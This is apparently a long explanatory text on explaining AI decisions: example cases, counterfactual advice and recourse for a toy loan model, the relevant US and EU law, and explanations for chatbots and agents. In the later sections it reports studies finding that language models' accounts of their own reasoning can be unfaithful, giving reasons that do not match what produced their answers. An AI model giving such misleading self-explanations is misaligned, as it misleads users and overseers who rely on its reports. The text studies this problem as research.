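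It is less clear that the steps improved people's understanding of the model. Participants estimated real prices and salaries, and could do well by copying the adjusted average. One student did roughly that, checking only that the adjustments went in a sensible direction. The experiment also had no group without examples, so it shows adjusted cases are better than unadjusted ones, but not how much either helps compared with showing the prediction alone.

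Five property professionals who tried the method liked changing one feature at a time, as they do in their own work. One welcomed the in-between houses as extra reference points because real comparable houses are often scarce. Another objected that the in-between houses had never sold, so they had no market price, and that adjusting from one to the next could increase the uncertainty. The professionals wanted the display to clearly mark these houses as hypothetical.

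The objection to invented examples is sound when the aim is to value a house, but weaker when the aim is to explain the model, because the model gives a genuine output even for an invented house. An applicant who wants to know how the loan model works can learn as much from an invented case similar to their own as from a real one.

Zhang and colleagues do not recommend the full method to lay users for everyday tasks, because the less technical students struggled with the calculations in its spreadsheet. A loan explanation with three features and three steps is much less demanding, but nobody has tested whether applicants could follow it.

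### Too many differences and mixed outcomes

The second neighbour differs from the applicant in all three features. Without the steps, any one of them or any combination could explain the different decisions, which makes seven possibilities. If six features differed, there would be 63. The students in Zhang and colleagues' sessions coped by relying on the one or two most similar cases and ignoring the rest. If a model has many features, a case slightly further away that differs in only one or two of them may be a better example than the nearest neighbour.

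Showing two similar cases with opposite outcomes narrows down the possible reasons for a decision, but people may not like it. Gates and colleagues asked 89 people to rate explanations from a program that predicted whether drinkers were over the legal limit. Showing the most similar case together with the nearest case that had the opposite outcome was less convincing than showing the most similar case alone, and it lowered trust in the program. A table of similarities and differences did about as well as the single case. Most participants had a background in science or technology, so lay users may react differently. The program was also wrong about half the time, so some loss of trust was reasonable. The ratings don't show whether the second case confused people or made them think.

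Example cases can have mixed outcomes for two reasons, and the explanation should make clear which applies. The case may be close to the model's dividing line, as with the applicant's two neighbours. The outcomes may also come from different sources. If bank staff once approved someone whom the model would have refused, her record will seem to contradict the model. Labelling each outcome as "the model's decision" or "the bank's decision at the time" prevents this confusion.

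When many neighbours disagree, a count is easier to read than a row of conflicting cases. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents a display for heart recordings that shows the individual neighbours and a summary of them. Users can also alter the recording and watch the output change. In a loan version, the applicant could see that the model refused seven of her ten nearest neighbours, then lower her debt on the screen to see whether the debt was the reason.

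### Similar to the model but not to people

Users judge an example by how similar it looks, but the model may measure similarity differently. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with part-prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing small patches of it with prototypes, which are patches learned from training images. ProtoPNet, the best known, converts each patch into a list of numbers, measures how close it is to each prototype, and uses these similarity scores to choose the answer. Its explanation is then "this part of the bird looks like that part of another bird". The model uses these prototypes to reach its answer, unlike similar examples that a separate program retrieves afterwards.

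However, the resemblance is between numbers inside the network, and people may not see it. *HIVE* (2021) reports almost no correlation (0.06) between participants' similarity ratings and the scores of a related model, ProtoTree. Conversely, *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) shows that saving a picture as a compressed JPEG file can sharply lower its similarity score, although people see the same picture. Later designs have not reliably improved on this. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matching patches, and all but one of the newer methods produced less convincing matches than ProtoPNet.

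Even when two patches look alike, the user can't tell whether the model matched them by colour or shape, just as highlighting a region doesn't show which of its properties affected the decision. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, suggests a similar remedy of changing one property, such as colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches.

Tables of figures have a milder form of the same problem. The applicant may feel that the person most like her is a colleague of the same age, but the loan model doesn't use age or employer. She can see which similarities count from the heading "Applicants with similar income, debt and time in the job". A builder can also ask a few users to pick the most similar case from a handful, then check whether the distance measure ranks the same case closest. If the results regularly differ, users will probably find the examples unconvincing,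 however faithful they are to the model.

### Other people's records

The neighbours in a loan explanation may be real customers who never agreed to have their details shown to a refused applicant. Removing their names may not be enough, because someone who knows a neighbour's income and employment history could recognize her and learn her debt. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, lists this privacy risk as a general drawback of example explanations. Criticisms probably carry the greatest risk, since the method picks them for being unusual, and a small town may have only one high earner with a debt of 25.

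Rounding the figures offers some protection but can make the example false. If the builder rounds the second neighbour's income and debt to the nearest ten, she appears as an approved applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years in the job, but the model would score an applicant with those figures at 24 and refuse her.

It is safer to invent a case, run the model on it and label it as invented. This works for neighbours and adjusted cases, where only the model's response matters. The builder still has to check that the invented figures don't happen to match a real record.

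Invented cases can't replace real ones when the explanation is about the training data itself. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) examines a method that shows users the training records that most influenced a prediction. The method measures a record's influence by how much the model's error on the case would change if the builder trained the model without that record. An invented person was not in the training data and so has no influence to measure. For such explanations, the bank has to either get its customers' consent or show the records only to staff who already have permission to see them.

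## Showing people what would change the decision

An invented case can also show the refused applicant how to get approved, such as by paying her debt down from 10 to 6. Recourse is the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision through one's own actions, and a change is actionable if the person can carry it out. A counterfactual can be true of the model without being actionable. For example, the model would also approve her after five years in the job, but she needs the money now. Good advice therefore takes further design work, even when the builder has already explained the refusal well.

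### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the altered application x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term, weighted by λ, penalizes the difference between f(x′) and y′, and the second, d, is the distance between the two applications. The method repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

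Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. For income, the builder finds this deviation by taking the median income, working out how far each applicant is from it, and taking the median of those distances. If the deviation is 10 for income and 4 for both debt and years in the job, earning 8 more is a distance of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, while paying off 4 of debt or staying four more years is a distance of 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so the search changes her income.

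With a target score of 30 and λ at 0.01, the total is smallest at an income of 43, because missing the target by five points adds so little to it. The best income is 47.5 with λ at 0.1, and 47.95 with λ at 1. As λ grows, the best income approaches 48 but never reaches it, and the model would still refuse her at 47.95. The builder therefore has to round up and run the model on the result before showing it to anyone.

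Adding up plain differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features. If the builder squared the scaled differences before adding them, the search would return a plan in which she earns about 3.5 more, pays off about 1.1 and stays just over a year longer. That is harder to remember and carry out. With a neural network, the search can also get stuck on a poor answer, so Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting values. They keep the best result, and the others can serve as alternatives.

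### What the formula leaves out

The search changed income because incomes vary widely among applicants, but that has little to do with how easily this applicant could get a raise. The formula also doesn't include any information about which changes are possible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple unscaled distance, the search assigned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 to race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search changed the black students' race to white and gave two other students earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. Dividing by each feature's spread brought the grades back to normal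 values.

Builders can prevent much of this by marking some features as fixed and giving others a direction or a limit. For instance, years in the job can only go up unless she changes jobs. In workshop slides that use data on 10,459 credit customers, Aas (2026) treats an outside risk estimate as fixed. Aas scores search methods on how often they break such limits, how large their suggested changes are and how often those changes reverse the decision.

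Holding a feature such as race constant keeps it out of the advice but can also hide discrimination. When a counterfactual changes a student's race, that is evidence that the model used race in that student's case. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignored it, because each counterfactual describes only some of the things the decision depended on. It would be sensible to also run the search without restrictions and send those results to whoever checks the model for bias.

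A permitted change may still be unrealistic when combined with the rest of the application. Aas cites a definition under which a plausible counterfactual resembles the known data and respects the correlations among features. Suppose the applicant gets her income of 48 by moving to a new employer. Her time in the job falls to zero, she scores 28, and the model refuses her again, because she would now need an income of 50.

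A single counterfactual may depend on something the person can't change even though another change would work, so Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several different ones. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds that people differ in which actions they prefer and how burdensome they think those actions are. The options have to differ in kind, since a debt of 6 and a debt of 5.9 don't give the person a meaningful choice.

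### Why a ranking is not a plan

Each of these changes would bring the applicant to exactly 30 points:

| New values | What she would have to do |
|---|---|
| Income 48 | Get a raise of 20 per cent |
| Debt 6 | Pay off 4 thousand |
| 5 years in the job | Wait four years |
| Income 44 and debt 8 | Get a raise of 10 per cent and pay off 2 thousand |

Income had the largest attribution when she was compared with the average applicant, so a ranked list would lead her to ask for a raise. But she may have no chance of earning 20 per cent more, yet be able to put aside 250 dollars a month. The attributions don't show how much a feature would have to change, how hard that would be for her, or whether changing one feature would be enough.

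A plan also has to allow for time. At 250 dollars a month, she needs 16 months to pay off 4 thousand. After 12 months, however, she will have paid off 3 thousand and will have two years in the job, which gives her 40 − 14 + 4 = 30. If her income stays the same, she can reapply four months earlier than the table shows. Some recent methods produce a series of actions instead of a single step, which makes it easier to account for such side effects.

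### A rule, a case or a range

The same advice can take the form of a rule, a case or a range. A rule might read, "If your debt is 6 or less and your income and time in the job have not fallen, the model approves." A case might read, "The model would approve an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and one year in the job." A range gives limits for every feature at once, such as an income of at least 44, a debt of at most 8 and at least one year in the job. Anyone who meets all three limits gets a loan, because even the worst combination scores 30.

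Builders can't make a range by joining two options. "Income between 40 and 48 and debt between 6 and 10" covers the first two rows of the table, but it also covers the application the model just refused. Only some range methods check that every combination inside the limits would change the decision.

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared ranges with single counterfactuals among 252 American adults. Each participant answered questions about twelve refused loan applications, with an explanation of each refusal on the screen. They had to pick the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on an altered application, or say which feature of an approved application had the least room to change before it would be refused. People shown ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers out of 12, compared with 5.46 for people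 shown single counterfactuals. The range group was also more confident and thought it understood the system better.

Many people who saw single counterfactuals assumed that an application close to the suggested one would probably succeed. This assumption is risky. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 39, a debt of 6 and one year in the job is very close to the suggested case but scores 29, while someone with an income of 60, a debt of 12 and one year in the job is far from it and scores 38.

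The gap is this large partly because of how the questions were written. VanNostrand and colleagues created the answers by adjusting applications that fitted the explanation, so people with ranges could check many of them against the limits. A single counterfactual often didn't contain the information needed. Ranges are still an advantage for someone deciding when to reapply, but this result isn't evidence that the range group had learned how the model worked. Presenting the explanation as a table, text or number lines made no clear difference to understanding. People were faster with number lines than with text, taking about six minutes to answer all the questions compared with eight.

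In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) also tested people without the explanation in front of them. They recruited 236 people online, almost all with degrees, to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI model. Participants got either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or a range. The counterfactuals and ranges described changes to the house that would lower the model's price by 50,000.

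In the first 20 trials, participants saw the house, the model's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The range group's estimates were significantly closer than those of the group with no explanation. In the next 20, participants saw only the house and guessed both the true price and the model's price, and the groups didn't differ on either. In the last 30, they chose whether the AI's estimate or their own should count. The range group chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation, but only when all ten features of the house were visible.

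Röber and colleagues call the design "within-subjects" in their abstract, which would mean that everyone saw every kind of explanation. But according to their methods section, each person was in only one of the four groups, so the comparisons are between different people. They also claim in the abstract that ranges are superior to the other explanations, but they found no significant differences among the three types. Ranges did significantly better than giving no explanation, and single counterfactuals narrowly missed doing so, which is much weaker evidence than showing that ranges beat single counterfactuals.

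The two studies are fairly consistent. Ranges help people while they can look at them, but there is little sign that people come away understanding the model better. The extra reliance in the house study was probably harmless, since participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But the study didn't vary the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether ranges would also lead people to follow a bad model. The participants also weren't trying to change decisions about themselves.

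Ranges need careful wording at their outer limits. VanNostrand and colleagues give an example with an income range of 412 to 1,013 dollars, and a reader who earns more might think that she earns too much. The method guarantees approval inside the range, but the model may also approve people outside it. If more income never hurts, as in the loan model, the builder should leave out the upper limit.

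### Changes people understand and prefer

People may find some kinds of change easier to grasp than others. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 people predicted whether an app would judge drinkers to be over the legal driving limit. Two features were categorical (gender, and a full or empty stomach) and three were numerical (units of alcohol, body weight and drinking time). After each of 40 practice cases, one group read a counterfactual (with 3 units instead of 4, John would have passed), another read a cause (John was over the limit because of his 4 units), and a third read only the outcome. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

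Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time, the cause group 61.4 per cent and the outcome group 59.0 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and outcome groups was significant. Although the counterfactual group had learned hardly more than the cause group, it was much more satisfied and trusting.

The kind of feature mattered more. In the second round, people were more accurate about the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, than about body weight and drinking time, and their accuracy had improved with practice only for the categorical ones. This happened whichever explanation they had read. Warren and colleagues suspect that the real cause may be the number of values each feature had, since drinking time had 60 and gender had two. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024),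 reports the same advantage for categorical features alongside two further experiments with 136 and 211 people, and proposes a method that prefers categorical changes.

It would be a mistake to apply this finding mechanically. Participants did best on gender, which is useless as advice, and the experiment measured predictions, not what people would do. If the bank told the applicant to move from "high" to "moderate" debt, she would understand but wouldn't know how much to pay off. The explanation can give her both the category and the amount, as in "Bring your debt into the lower band, which is 6 thousand or less."

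Few studies have tested what makes advice good for the person receiving it. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21 per cent of which included tests with users. They also mention an experiment in which people seemed to prefer three or four changed features, although most search methods aim for as few as possible. VanNostrand and colleagues describe a loan study in which several counterfactuals improved understanding more than a single one did, and a game in which people learned faster from the closest counterfactuals than from the most plausible ones. Insisting on plausible counterfactuals may therefore make the model somewhat harder to learn, but an applicant who wants a loan needs a plan she can carry out more than she needs to understand the model quickly.

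*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarizes research in which people generally considered counterfactuals more actionable than importance scores, especially after bad news. But counterfactuals that don't fit a person's needs may be worse than a feature list. People prefer personal plans to generic ones and are more satisfied if they can state their preferences, but they don't reliably like the advice more when it follows those preferences. This may be because people value being asked, or because they don't know in advance which changes they would accept. The builder can let the applicant rule out options after seeing them, instead of relying on a questionnaire beforehand.

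The direction of the comparison may matter too. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), the researcher Ulrike Kuhl suggests that showing people how they could have done better suits tasks where they are trying to improve, and that this may have raised their motivation and performance. An approved loan applicant has less use for such advice and may prefer to know how much more she could safely borrow.

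In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) studied how people act on suggestions. Participants had a budget for feeding an invented creature, and only three of the five available plants affected its health. One group got no suggestions. The other two set limits on the number of leaves and could get suggestions from a search method, DiCE for one group and UFCE for the other. DiCE balances closeness against variety, while UFCE looks for the nearest solution that changes up to three features. Both groups with suggestions identified the important plants better than the group without, and the UFCE group scored highest in the game. DiCE users more often wasted their budget by changing the two irrelevant plants.

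The study was small, with 70 people in the analysis. Only 20 of them used UFCE, a method that members of the team had developed. UFCE also got higher ratings for actionability, 3.85 against 3.39 out of 5. But for those ratings, people were asked whether they had learned from the suggestions how to choose a good diet, not whether they could carry the suggestions out.

### Following the advice and gaining nothing

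Advice can raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose the applicant borrows 4 thousand from her brother to pay down her debt, and the bank's form has no field for family loans. Her recorded debt falls to 6 thousand and the model approves her, but she still owes 10 thousand and is no better able to repay a new loan. The bank's advice may have helped her get a loan she can't repay.

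For each change it suggests, the bank should ask whether people who make that change become more likely to repay. It can't tell this from its records alone, because people who already have small debts may differ in many ways from people who have just paid off large ones. It would get better evidence by following applicants who acted on the advice. Until it has that evidence, the bank can write in the letter, "These changes would alter our model's decision, but they may not make the loan easier for you to afford." It can also say that she should pay off the debt from savings or income.

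Other advice becomes wrong while the applicant is following it. If the bank raises its threshold from 30 to 33 while she is saving, she will score 30 after a year, as it advised, and be refused again. Even a method that guarantees its counterfactuals can do so only for the current model. VanNostrand and colleagues warn that advice that doesn't work wastes people's effort and may expose the system's owner to legal liability.

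The bank could build in a margin by telling her to reach a debt of 5.5 after a year, which would give her 33 points. That protects her against this update, but she would have to pay off another 1.5 thousand, unnecessarily if the threshold stayed at 30. A promise to honour the advice for 18 months would put the risk on the bank, which controls the updates. If the bank can't promise that, it should at least date the letter and warn her that the model may change.

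Even without an update, a plan that only just reaches the threshold can easily fail. If interest adds $100 to a $6,000 debt before the bank processes her application, her score drops from 30 to 29.8. This alone is a good reason to recommend a small margin.

### The reasons that the law requires

US and EU law gives people a right to reasons for some decisions, but it doesn't generally require advice they can act on. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can give "length of residence"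 as a reason without adding that it was too short.

The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In the loan model, the first comparison makes income the main reason. If applicants who just passed have an average income of 42, a debt of 8 and two years in the job, the second makes debt the main reason, accounting for 4 of the 8 missing points. Both notices would be true. The second is closer to what the applicant needs to know, but neither includes an amount.

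European law comes closer to counterfactuals. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that people must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, doesn't meet that standard.

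The court added that it could be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. For example, the explanation could say, "With a debt of 6 instead of 10, your assessment would have been positive." The ruling doesn't require the change to be one the person could make. A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

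Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

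Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A lender could argue that its credit model isn't legally high-risk until then, which would leave the new right with little practical effect. Systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

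## Using the three forms with chatbots and AI agents

The loan model produces one score, so there is only one output to explain. A chatbot's answer may contain twenty claims, some right and some wrong. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in a series of steps, can go wrong at any of them. The builder therefore has to decide which claims or steps need explaining.

The explanation may also come from the model itself. When a customer asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the chatbot will nearly always produce a reason. But it generates that reason the same way as any other text, so the reason may not match what led to the answer.

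Features, examples and rules all have versions for text and plans:

| Form | What the user sees | What links it to the answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Highlighted words | Software calculates the highlights from the model | Why those words mattered |
| Feature | Cited passages | The model had the passages before it answered, if the software retrieved them first | Whether the model relied on them |
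| Example | Similar past cases | The same as for cited passages | Which similarities counted |
| Example | Matching training text | The model learned from this text, among much else | Whether this text shaped the answer |
| Rule | A principle the model states | The same model wrote the answer and the principle | Whether the model follows the principle in other cases |
| Rule | Constraints the user wrote | The constraints were part of the request, and software can check the result against them | Why the model chose this plan |

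### Highlights and citations

Word highlighting suits decisions that depend on single words. It is less useful for spotting fake product reviews, because real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognize fakes, then instructed ChatGPT to explain its verdicts using the same kinds of clues. One explanation was that the reviewer had bought the product as a Christmas present for a daughter and also as a birthday present for a son, a contradiction that highlighted words can't express.

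Another 166 people compared the written explanations with word highlighting for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (text much better), the text averaged 1.31 for understandability, 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.20 for help with decisions. These ratings are opinions, and those for understandability and satisfaction were hardly separate, with a correlation of 0.99. The study didn't measure how well participants could tell fake reviews from real ones. ChatGPT had also classified all the reviews correctly, so the study didn't test whether a persuasive text would lead people to accept a wrong classification.

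It is also unclear what the text explained. Naveed and colleagues did not intend it to reproduce the classifier's logic, and ChatGPT wrote the final version from an earlier explanation without seeing the review again. The highlights came from a different classifier. Even so, the text scored much higher on understandability, which included a question about which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent.

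Citations have a similar problem if the software looks for sources only after the model has answered, because a passage found then may support a claim but played no part in producing it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that instead cites the calculations behind its figures. The agent analyses website visits by calling functions that filter and count them. The software records each calculation in a table, and the agent tags every figure in its answer with the corresponding entry.

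Suppose the agent answers that 31.3 per cent of users abandon their purchase. Pointing at the figure opens a panel showing that the agent selected mobile visitors from South Africa. Of these, 67.3 per cent put something in their cart and 36 per cent reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. The user can see that the percentage refers to all these visitors, not just those with something in their cart. The panel shows the calculation that produced the figure, but not why the agent chose to report it.

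Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, all of whom did some data analysis at work. Participants rated ten statements with the citation panel, with programming code or with no explanation. Every statement was correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second. All ratings used a scale from −3 to 3.

| Average rating | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
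| Perceived accuracy, first experiment | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Perceived accuracy of correct statements, second experiment | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Perceived accuracy of wrong statements, second experiment | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Reported understanding of the agent's steps, first experiment | 2.40 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Reported understanding of the agent's steps, second experiment | 1.77 | 1.90 | 0.97 |

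The first experiment can't show whether people judged well or were just persuaded, because believing everything was the right response. Citations look much better in the second, but the panel marked the errors in red and the code didn't, so people may have just believed the red marking. In real use, the software would have to find the errors first, and the experiment didn't test what people do when the software misses one.

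Citations also lost their advantage in reported understanding once there were errors. One participant couldn't see how the mistakes had happened because they found the steps very clear. Law and colleagues caution that they measured perceptions, not whether people made better decisions.

### Matching text from the training data

A chatbot can also show passages from the text it learned from, much as the loan applicant can see similar past cases. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It needs access to the complete training data, which most companies keep private. The tool works like this:

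1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the longer and more unusual ones, up to about one for every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how well they match the question and answer, and use brighter highlights for the better matches.

A sorted index lets the tool search the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds. People still use it with newer models, and Simon Willison tried it with Olmo 3 in November 2025.

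In one example, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the same words in OLMo's training data, and the user could follow a link to the original web page and judge whether to believe it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the date from many other pages with different wording, and the matching page may be wrong.

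The lack of a good match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text itself. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on programs with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source of longer pieces of code no longer ranked first.

Influence functions come closer to explaining why a model gave an answer, because they estimate how much each training document shaped it, regardless of the document's wording. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that used them to find out where a model's social reasoning comes from. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding to run on trillions of tokens. For now, someone using a chatbot can get matching text within seconds, but not a reliable estimate of what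 influenced the answer.

### Checking a plan against the user's rules

When an AI system draws up a plan, users can supply the rules themselves. In *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the user labels each rule as hard (children must wear flotation devices in the pool) or soft (keep a relaxing pace). The software translates the hard rules and the finished plan into a formal language, and a program called a model checker then lists the hard rules the plan breaks. For soft rules, a language model gives a rating of one to five stars and a written comment.

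The list of broken rules tells users what is wrong with the plan rather than why the model wrote it, and this is probably more useful to someone organizing a wedding. But the list is reliable only if the software translates the user's rules correctly. One user asked for the cook to get a snack during cooking, and the software translated this as a snack at any time, so a plan that fed the cook after dinner would pass. U-Define reduces this risk by translating each rule back into ordinary language for the user to approve.

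Lee and colleagues report 83 per cent accuracy for translating rules, but this figure measures how closely the characters in the translations matched those in a version the researchers wrote. A harmless difference in a label can therefore lower the figure much more than a missing condition does.

Twelve everyday users tried four versions of the system, with both kinds of rule, only hard rules, only soft rules or neither. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than the one with neither, and went through fewer rounds of correcting their constraints. Comparing the full version with the soft-only version better shows what the hard rules contributed. People again needed fewer rounds with the full version, but their ratings of the two didn't differ significantly.

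Even the number of rounds is hard to interpret. Checking hard rules took about three minutes each time, and participants made the fewest changes when they had only hard rules, partly because of the wait. The study didn't score the finished plans, so it can't show whether they were better.

Half the participants became frustrated when the software misread a hard rule or missed a violation, because they had expected strict enforcement. Five found the comments on soft rules wordy or "opinion-like". Another participant asked how a plan that broke hard rules could get five stars. A builder can avoid that contradiction by withholding the stars until the plan passes every hard rule.

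### Reasons and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether people could tell right AI answers from wrong ones when the errors weren't marked in red. It recruited 125 school leavers who knew some science and mathematics but usually not enough to solve the problems, which came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The study split participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), and the third saw a summary of the trace instead. The last two groups saw reasons written after the answer. One was given only reasons for the answer, and the other was given reasons for and against it.

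| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People given reasons on both sides did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people given no explanation. One-sided reasons made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2 and 58.0 per cent is about four judgements.

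The paper also concludes that traces and one-sided reasons increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, but its figures don't support this. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest in the group shown only the answer, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 41.9 for traces, 43.9 for one-sided reasons and 40.9 for reasons on both sides. Traces barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers.

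The results show more clearly that people's own ratings are a poor guide to whether a reasoning trace helps them judge an answer correctly. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7 per cent of their judgements were correct. A builder who chose traces by these ratings could easily choose ones that mislead people.

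### Testing a model's account of itself

A written reason usually implies something about other cases, so a builder can test it. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells the refused applicant, "Your debt of 10 is too high for your income of 40." The test has four steps:

1. Change the application. One version lowers her debt to 6, and another leaves her debt and income alone but gives her five years in the job.
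2. Ask people what the explanation implies for each version. It suggests an approval for the first and a refusal for the second.
3. Run both versions through the model. Each scores exactly 30, so the model approves both.
4. Compare the predictions with those of people who saw only the original decision.

The explanation passes with the first version but fails with the second because it leaves out time in the job. A builder who changed only the debt would miss this. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early use of this test for explanations written by language models, told people to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use common knowledge only to fill gaps. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so it is best to run each changed question more than once.

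Large models fail such tests too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Overall, though, Mayne and colleagues found that such explanations were useful. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models predicted the answer to each changed question, with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

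(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20 per cent. The 18 models' explanations produced between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible gain. The average was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes and 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. For the ten models with published figures on misleading explanations, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

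This improvement doesn't mean that the models were describing how they had reached their answers, because most of it came from information that an outsider could supply. Explanations written by a model from another family that had given the same answer produced about nine-tenths as much improvement. The remaining tenth was a consistent advantage for self-explanations, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some access to their own workings.

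A model's explanations seem to help people predict its answers less than they help language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer changed yes-or-no questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Part of that gain may have come from considering each question a second time. Language models doing the same task gained about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on which model made the predictions. Builders therefore can't rely on language models to stand in for users when testing explanations.

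Participants' comments help explain the small gain. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. They had trouble when the question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention, and a vivid but irrelevant detail could lead them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

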